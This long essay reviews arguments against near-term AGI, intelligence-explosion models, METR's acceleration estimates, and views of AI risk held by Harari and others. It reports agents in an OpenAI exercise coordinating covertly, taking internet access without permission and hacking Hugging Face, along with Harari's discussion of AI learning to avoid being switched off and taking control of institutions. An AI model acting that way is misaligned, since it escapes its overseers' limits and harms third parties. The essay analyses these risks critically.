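In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They accept that the mind is physical but deny that anyone can model it. Computers, they argue, can only run mathematical models, while human intelligence comes from a complex system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and changes its behaviour with context. Mathematicians can model such systems only in part, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no program can reproduce what the whole system does.

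Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, a $100 stake is worth about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has 52 cents.

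Machine learning's guarantees depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met in human life, which is non-ergodic, so good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future. But a method can work without a guarantee. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation.

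Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a computer could not simulate a brain, because it would need the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI companies are not trying to do that. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path and could not predict an open environment. That matters less than they suggest, because the original person could not predict it either, and the copy should cope about as well.

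*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) makes the standard objection that these arguments show only practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. Smith came close to conceding this when the first edition of the book he co-wrote appeared, saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022). *Your Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also treats it as an open question whether some mathematics could fully model complex systems.

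Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the use of test scores as evidence of general ability. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorisation inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

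They predict that machines will fail on sequences "absent from their training material". Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, but it found one with Alpöge, which came out on 20 November, six weeks after the essay. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open situations they have in mind. They want machines to be tested on continually renewed, unseen tasks, and expect them to fail. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are a partial test of this kind, because they are new to the model but also have fixed rules. Scores on them rose steeply this year.

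## Narayanan and Kapoor on slow change

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if AI keeps improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They published the essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Readers have since treated the two as rivals.

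Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI like other powerful technologies, not like a new species. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, and they expect it to affect jobs more than many economists do. *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from diffusion, the spread of those products into everyday life. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built around one is a product. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using a product, and adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. A company may need years to reorganise its departments around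 a better model that a laboratory can train in months.

Electricity is their main example. Many factory owners first used an electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. According to the economic historian Paul David, large productivity gains came roughly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. By then manufacturers had redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

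The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not make AI like earlier technologies. A chatbot can help a manager redesign an office, whereas an electric motor could not help a factory owner decide where to put it. Chatbots also reach customers over internet connections they already have.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) answers that people can have access to a product without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to reasoning automatically, so redesigning the product avoided much of the delay caused by slow-changing habits.

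In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say they now think the feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast has a real cause. They had previously dismissed that feeling as a cognitive bias. Early internet users had years to get used to the technology while computers became cheaper, but each new AI feature reaches everybody at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use something new.

### Where mistakes are costly

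Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI in safety-critical work to lag decades behind its technical ability. Developers cannot test a complicated model in every situation where it will be used. Epic, an American health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in a hospital study. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

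Regulation, professional rules and the threat of malpractice suits also cause delay. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024. Institutions can also resist change that everybody wants. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

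For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on exam results. Passing a bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers' daily work consists of other tasks.

This part of the argument is persuasive for hospitals but much less so for software, where a company can deploy an agent without a regulator's approval. AI research is mostly software, and the companies doing it are the most eager users of their own products.

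### Capability and power

In discussing danger, the essay also distinguishes a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people let the system control. A highly capable model that can only draft payments for an accountant to approve has less power over a firm's money than a simple program that can send them.

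Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor safeguards outside the model. Engineers can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and add fail-safes that stop it. The guide says that controlling AI this way, without first ensuring that it has the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

As a general policy, Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance through better computer security and more capable public institutions. They oppose attempts to restrict advanced models to a few organizations. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce, and that dependence on a few companies would let one failure spread widely. In 2025 they added that resilience matters for diffuse harms, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, which few people had predicted.

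An incident in July 2026 is a difficult case for this view. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity exercises to do in isolation from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had neglected ordinary precautions. But they also hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. This incident happened during a company's own tests, and slow adoption elsewhere offers no protection against that.

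### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay said so little about recursive self-improvement, on which his forecast depends. They replied that an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if self-improvement was achieved.

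The two sides also disagree about what a good forecast looks like. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would be like, Narayanan and Kapoor said much like 2025. They would not describe 2035 in any detail, because they think it depends on choices people have yet to make. They note that Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* wrote an essay in 2021 about what AI would be like in 2026. His technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his social ones mostly were not. This record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects are harder to predict than its abilities, but it is also a reason to take Kokotajlo's technical forecasts seriously.

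Narayanan and Kapoor did make two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution had not made people as good as possible at either task. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes tools and training, so biology does not set a fixed limit on it. The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests.

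In November 2025 the two groups agreed in a joint statement that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. This narrowed the dispute considerably, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself.

In 2026 they wrote a paper with four colleagues on how to measure the reliability of AI agents. They have also planned an early warning system for AI abilities that could transform particular industries. If AI gained those abilities and the industries still changed slowly, that would be strong evidence for their account of diffusion.

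### The bottleneck argument

The case against an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, often rests on bottlenecks. Computer engineers use a simple formula for them, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of research work *s* times and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so the whole project speeds up by

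1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 90 per cent of the work on a one-year project ten times as fast as people, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 years, a speed-up of 5.3. Even if AI did its share instantly, people would still need a tenth of a year for theirs, so the speed-up could not exceed ten.

| Share of work sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
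| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, so the formula is a better argument against runaway growth than against very fast change.

The formula also treats *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, as fixed. Better AI can increase that share, and an increase from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. If experiments become quick to run while choosing good ones remains slow, a laboratory can run more of them and choose less carefully. The formula also measures only speed, so it leaves out any gain from better ideas.

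Other omissions favour the critics. Ten times as much research may produce less than ten times as much progress, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Experiments also need computer chips, and faster researchers may wait longer for their turn to use them.

### What if AI does all the research?

Chan and colleagues consider the case where *p* reaches 1 and the ceiling disappears. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

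Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

A larger λ means extra labour helps more, and a larger β means ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. If AI does all the research, better software provides proportionally more labour, so *E* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), so it rises if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

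Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years if the first again takes 4.5 months.

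The data cannot yet rule out the slower case. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates exclude improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make them too low.

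The calculation also leaves out several obstacles that the paper discusses separately. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot cause an explosion. A big training run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues cite Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) on how the time between rounds of research affects the outcome. They have no direct data on which tasks will resist automation. They conclude that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for.

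### "No one can"

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues attack this paper directly. They argue that nobody can give a precise route to AGI, because anyone who knew how to build it would have done so already. Progress needs better model designs, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck, and it might also need a breakthrough in cognitive science. They see no reason to expect machines to find a route that people cannot, and call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless".

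Narayanan and Kapoor's best point is that AI research may be missing an idea. In Chan and colleagues' equation, more research labour always yields more progress, but twenty million automated researchers might all be working on the wrong approach. The equation also reduces AI progress to one number, and Chan and colleagues admit they don't know how that number should combine cheaper models with more capable ones.

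The rest of the argument is too strong. Nobody had a precise route to today's language models either. Developers made them larger, tested them and kept what worked. Nor is it true that anyone who knew how to build AGI would already have built it, since carrying out a plan takes time and money. And AI systems have now found mathematical proofs that no person knew how to find, so a machine can sometimes solve a problem that its makers could not.

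Hattiangadi and colleagues also say that the paper predicts full automation of AI research by 2028. But the paper describes "tentative extrapolations" in which, by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects lasting months, and says only that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is stronger than their premises justify. They call imminent AGI "highly uncertain" but then say that any rational estimate of the danger must be tiny. An estimate that low would require near certainty that a bottleneck exists, but they are uncertain whether one does.

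### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The day after that essay appeared, METR published the most detailed evidence so far on research speed. Without payment, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of test scores 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

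Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

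Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. That gave it a financial reason to make its progress look fast. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI has generally done best.

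Anthropic says that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Under the bottleneck formula, even if that work took no time, research and development would be only 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, AI must also be helping a good deal with the work that people still direct, or test scores must be rising faster than research is progressing. AI was already writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May, so a doubling of the overall pace also suggests that the remaining work holds progress back.

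People worried about fast progress took the report as confirmation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group behind that scenario has also moved its forecast earlier. Its November update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

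A doubled pace counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 judgment that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, but it doesn't show that each speed-up will produce another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for such acceleration, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

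In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. These findings match what the bottleneck argument predicts.

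On 29 November, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do this without changing the overall rate of progress, so the two statements are compatible. The company's incentives also differed, because a safety report that found acceleration might have obliged it to take further precautions, while an interview is a chance to advertise. The October report is the better evidence because it is based on measurements, but DeepMind made those measurements itself.

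### Who is using AI, and to what effect

Surveys of workers support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). That is rapid uptake for a product four years old, but most workers still use it only occasionally, if at all.

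Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that AI use is also rising gradually among American businesses, a quarter of which use it. The important exception is computing and publishing firms, where the share is above 60 per cent. AI is therefore spreading fastest in the industry that builds it, where AI companies' predictions most depend on adoption.

Data on profits support the slow view more strongly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a possible explanation. AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not the bottleneck, and in competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the extra output to fight harder.

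AI companies' revenue growth is evidence for the fast view. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers who were only experimenting would be unlikely to increase their spending so quickly. But they may be paying for AI well before they have learned to profit from it.

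Employment data are the hardest to interpret. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report treats AI only as a possible cause. If AI is the main cause, it is changing work faster than electricity did, and in a way that surveys of current employees would miss. But the decline began when chatbots were new and agents could do very little, so AI is unlikely to explain its early part.

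## Harari on intelligence without consciousness

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, does not deny that superintelligence may be near, although he often appears alongside AI sceptics. Deccan Herald more accurately puts him among the "doomsayers", separately from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who considers current AI overrated. Harari is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and has signed open letters calling for limits on advanced AI.

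In August 2026 Harari told The Economist that, on present trends, AI would probably surpass people within ten years and then take control, though he added that losing control was not inevitable, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). His date is an impression formed without a forecasting method. It is later than most of the AI companies' dates but well before 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in October how much time people had to act, he answered, "Nobody has any idea", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

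Harari disputes four common assumptions: that human ability is the right measure of AI, that a very intelligent machine would be conscious, that AI will not be dangerous until it reaches AGI, and that nobody can stop any of it.

### The wrong yardstick

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari calls "human-level intelligence" a deeply misleading measure (summarised in CleanTechnica's *How “Move 37” Revealed The Perils Of AI*, 2024). He thinks AI is developing a different kind of intelligence rather than approaching the human kind, and he suggests that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him making the same comparison a year earlier, when he said that this alien was coming from California instead of outer space.

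His main example is the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 37 of the second game, but the move later proved pivotal. People had played Go for over 2,500 years without discovering the idea behind it. AlphaGo's makers could not explain how the program had chosen the move.

The example suits AlphaGo better than language models. AlphaGo got much of its strength from playing against itself, whereas a language model learns mostly from human writing and picks up many human habits. But the abilities of current systems are uneven by human standards. GPT-6 Astra outplayed the typical human tester at the ARC-AGI-3 games, while robots still struggle to button a shirt. An AI could be running a stock exchange long before one could fix a sink, so a government that waited for human-level AI might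 act too late.

Some questions do require comparing AI with humans, though, such as whether a machine will replace accountants. Harari makes this comparison himself when he says that AI will surpass us.

### Intelligence and feeling

Harari has argued since *Homo Deus* (2016) that intelligence and consciousness are separate. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain or love. People tend to assume the two go together because they do in humans. One of his examples was a taxi driver, who may enjoy music or look up at the stars, although passengers pay only to reach their destination. Waymo has since built the driverless taxi service he described, and its passengers do not seem to care whether the car feels anything.

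At Davos in January 2026, Harari said that "we have zero evidence that AIs can feel anything", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). In his view, an AI that has read countless love poems can describe love better than any poet, but "these are just words". Bender and Koller could agree with much of this, but unlike them, he thinks a machine without feelings or experience can still take over most of what people do with words.

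In the same talk he said that AI agents can acquire a "will to survive". This is consistent with his view that they have no mind if the claim is about behaviour. A program pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off, so it may learn to avoid being switched off without feeling any fear.

Harari also answered people who call AI "glorified autocomplete". He asked the audience to notice the next word that came to mind and say where it came from. Most people can't, so he doubted that human thought was so different from predicting the next word. This is a weak argument for similarity, because being unable to observe how a thought arises doesn't show that it arises by word prediction. It does show that people know less about their own thinking than the word "autocomplete" implies. The Othello experiments are better evidence, because in them a model trained to predict moves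 had built an internal representation of the board and used it.

Harari and Chomsky agree that language models have no minds, but Chomsky took this as a sign that the models would be incompetent, while Harari takes their competence for granted and worries about its consequences. At Davos he said that "AI already thinks better than many of us", but only as far as thinking consists of putting words in order. Chomsky's followers reject that description of language, and Harari offered no evidence of his own on the point. The models' performance since 2023 supports his view of their competence, including on the sentences that Chomsky chose, though it doesn't settle what thinking is.

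Harari's separation of intelligence from consciousness is harder to establish than he suggests. In his public talk *The next 50 years*, he said that science has no way to test whether an AI is conscious. If he is right, a lack of evidence that AI feels anything is only weak evidence that it doesn't. This doesn't weaken his argument about danger, which depends only on the premise that a machine can be capable whether or not it is conscious.

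Harari wants governments to ban AI from pretending to be conscious, according to the Taiwanese site cnyes's summary of his Economist interview. He expects AI systems to become skilled at displaying suffering and to lobby for their own rights, which no animal can do. But if nobody can tell real consciousness from pretence, the ban would also stop a conscious AI from saying that it is conscious.

### Tool or agent?

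Harari's best-known claim about AI is that it is an agent, not a tool. A tool cannot make decisions or invent anything. Gutenberg's press could not choose whether to print the Bible or the Quran, and it could not invent the radio. An atom bomb could not pick its target or invent the hydrogen bomb. Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, quotes him as saying that a drone with AI could choose which building to hit and also come up with a new weapon.

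To count as an agent in Harari's sense, a system must both act on its own and produce new ideas. A landmine goes off without anyone deciding to kill that particular person, and a thermostat turns the heating on by itself, but neither can produce new ideas. AlphaGo meets both conditions when playing Go but could do nothing else. Harari's distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and a system can be an agent without being dangerous.

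Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They could grant that AI makes decisions and still say that its power depends on what people connect it to. Electe's newsletter article *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* says that Harari "misplaces the agency" and that the real threat is duller than the one he describes. On this view, the people who build and deploy AI make the choices that matter.

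Harari compares AI to mercenaries, using a story that he admits is partly myth. Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Vortigern did not choose what they did after he hired them. Harari thinks leaders understand this risk with mercenaries but overlook it with AI.

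The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why both sides can sound right. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company, so calling them tools used for that purpose would be strange. But OpenAI had chosen to run them and had failed to isolate them properly. Calling an AI an agent fairly describes what it does, but it becomes misleading if saying "the AI decided" replaces asking who put it in a position to decide.

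Harari also makes weaker arguments. In his public talk he said that if AI were not an agent, the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it would be wasted. But the investment shows only what investors hope for, which may not be what they get. At Davos he said he had just heard that AIs had coined a word for humans, "the watchers", but watchers are common in science fiction, and a model could easily have learned the word there.

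In October he told Ressa that there was "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one", in history or in evolution. Taken literally, this is false. One fungus, which has no brain, makes infected ants climb a plant and bite into a leaf before it kills them. Boards of directors can also control people more intelligent than themselves. Neither example is very reassuring about AI, since the fungus had millions of years to evolve its method and directors can rely on courts run by other humans.

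### Money, law and religion

In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an April 2023 essay for The Economist, Harari wrote that AI had "hacked the operating system of our civilisation" by learning to use language. The best chatbots were far weaker then than they are today. He reasons that people run the world through institutions, which consist largely of words: laws, contracts, scriptures and bank ledgers. Something that handles words better than people do can therefore take over those institutions. He expects AI "bureaucrats" to do this rather than killer robots, and they would need neither bodies nor general intelligence.

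Harari's usual example is finance. Money works because strangers trust it, and financial products have become so complicated that few people understand them. He expects people to hand more decisions to AI, which will then invent financial products no human can understand. In a crash, a president's advisers might report that the AI recommends an action but nobody knows why. People would be like horses or cows, whose lives depend on sales and shares they cannot understand.

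Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor, asked Harari whether people would simply lose faith in such a system, as they did in 2007 and 2008. He replied that trust was moving from people to algorithms. According to the Russian translation of the interview in ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he gave two examples, cryptocurrency and social media. Cryptocurrency is a poor example because it follows fixed rules that people wrote and anyone can read. Social media is a much better one, because newspaper editors once decided what millions of people would discuss, and ranking algorithms that are nowhere near AGI now make many of those decisions. But people at the companies still decide what those algorithms should maximise.

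Harari's argument doesn't explain how being good with words would give an AI authority. A court's judgment consists of words, but a defendant obeys it because the judge holds an office and the state has police, so even a brilliant imitation of a judgment has no force. Harari asks what will happen to Judaism, which he says gives ultimate authority to words in books, once an AI knows those books best. But the rabbis of the Talmud did not base their authority on knowing more than God. In one famous passage, they outvote a voice from heaven on the grounds that the law is no longer in heaven.

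AI could still gain authority if people gave it some, so Harari attaches great importance to legal personhood, the right to own property, hold a bank account and sue. Corporations, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India already have it, but humans have always made decisions on their behalf, whereas an AI could make its own. In his public talk, Harari said that Argentina had announced plans to let AI operate companies with no humans involved. A court could freeze such a company's account, but there would be no executives to send to prison, a threat that partly keeps ordinary companies within the law.

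### Persuasion and intimacy

Harari describes persuasion as the other route to power. In GZERO World's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he warns that AI's growing ability to simulate intimacy could destroy trust between people. In the summary on cnyes, he adds that Hitler and Stalin could make a whole country listen to a speech but could not befriend every listener. A chatbot can be a close friend to millions of people at once and use what it learns about them to sell a product or a candidate.

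Experiments support the general idea that AI is good at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose work on donations bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, also found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. The donation findings matter more for Harari's argument because people gave real money rather than just changing a survey answer.

But Harari most fears the slow influence of a trusted companion, and success at winning a debate or raising money doesn't show that such influence would work.

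Hidden influence could be weak because users encounter so little of it. If a company made its chatbot covertly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, someone who seldom raised it would see very little argument, even over months of use. An open conversation, by contrast, could be entirely about the policy. A companion chatbot that someone had confided in for years might be more persuasive, because it would have more opportunities and could tailor its arguments to what the person had told it.

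Even a small shift in opinion could decide a close election if it affected votes and most chatbots pushed the same way. Open persuasion is easier to deal with because people know someone is trying to persuade them, and the other side can use a chatbot too.

Harari's early warning about elections has not held up especially well. In a passage of the 2023 essay that Econlib quotes, he asked readers to imagine AI mass-producing political content and fake news during the 2024 American presidential race. AI could do that by 2024, but there is no clear evidence that it changed the result.

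### Inevitability

Harari's interview with The Economist followed one in which Elon Musk predicted that AI would far surpass human intelligence, create enormous abundance and probably escape human control. Harari found the predictions about intelligence and control plausible but objected to the claim that nobody could do anything about them. According to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026), he said the people leading the AI revolution call it inevitable because that frees them of responsibility. He mocked the idea that the world's richest man, who runs one of the largest AI companies, was helpless.

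He also accused Musk of contradicting himself. Musk expects AI to take over within ten years but worries that immigration will cause a civil war in Britain in twenty. He expects money to disappear but wants to save it by cutting aid to Africa. These views conflict only if Musk means "inevitable" literally, because someone who thinks a takeover is likely but not certain can sensibly plan for a world in which it doesn't happen.

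Harari's point about responsibility concerns motives, so it can't show that the outcome is avoidable. A company head who stopped alone might give a competitor the lead. But that is a reason to seek an agreement between companies and governments, and Harari directs his appeals to governments and voters. He thinks time is short. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him as saying that people might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. ИноСМИ turned this into a warning that humanity could lose control that year.

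In October he told Ressa that he did not want to stop AI development, only the race to superintelligence, which he called "almost religious". Companies could concentrate on using existing systems in medicine and transport. This position fits his belief that people cannot control something more intelligent than they are, but it fits less well with his argument about language. If command of words is enough to take over banks and courts, existing systems are already part of the danger. He relies on narrower laws to deal with those systems, such as one denying AI legal personhood, which a parliament could pass without taking a view on when AGI will arrive.

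## Bender, Hanna and Gebru on the harms of AGI claims

Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru think talk of AGI does harm whether or not anyone can build it. They therefore object to taking superintelligence seriously at all, unlike Harari, who wants voters to take it seriously enough to stop the race towards it. Bender is one of the two linguists who made the octopus argument. Hanna, a sociologist, is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper.

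### The case against AGI talk

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary to suit the people raising money to build it. They cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit, a threshold a company could reach through subscription sales.

Hanna and Bender think belief in AGI has two main effects. First, it makes people expect a program that predicts words to do different work, such as solving homelessness. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Second, they think it provides "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Sam Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a small share of an AGI's computing power. Hanna and Bender find it absurd to suppose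 that time on a supercomputer would meet anyone's needs.

According to a KQED podcast transcript, Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con* (2025) discusses boosters, who expect AI to bring abundance, and doomers, who expect it to kill us. Bender and Hanna think the two groups have a lot in common, since both assume that an immensely powerful machine is coming.

The critics' argument depends on AGI's prospects more than they suggest. If AI were about to cure most diseases, the money spent on it would not be wasted. But a company that avoided blame for a faulty product would do harm in either case. The critics allege at least six kinds of harm, and each needs its own evidence.

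| Alleged harm | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Attention drawn from present harms | People or governments do less about bias, surveillance or job losses after hearing about extinction |
| Money misdirected | Investors earn poor returns, or governments fund AI in place of programmes that work better |
| Accountability dodged | Courts or the public blame a company less when it describes its software as an independent agent |
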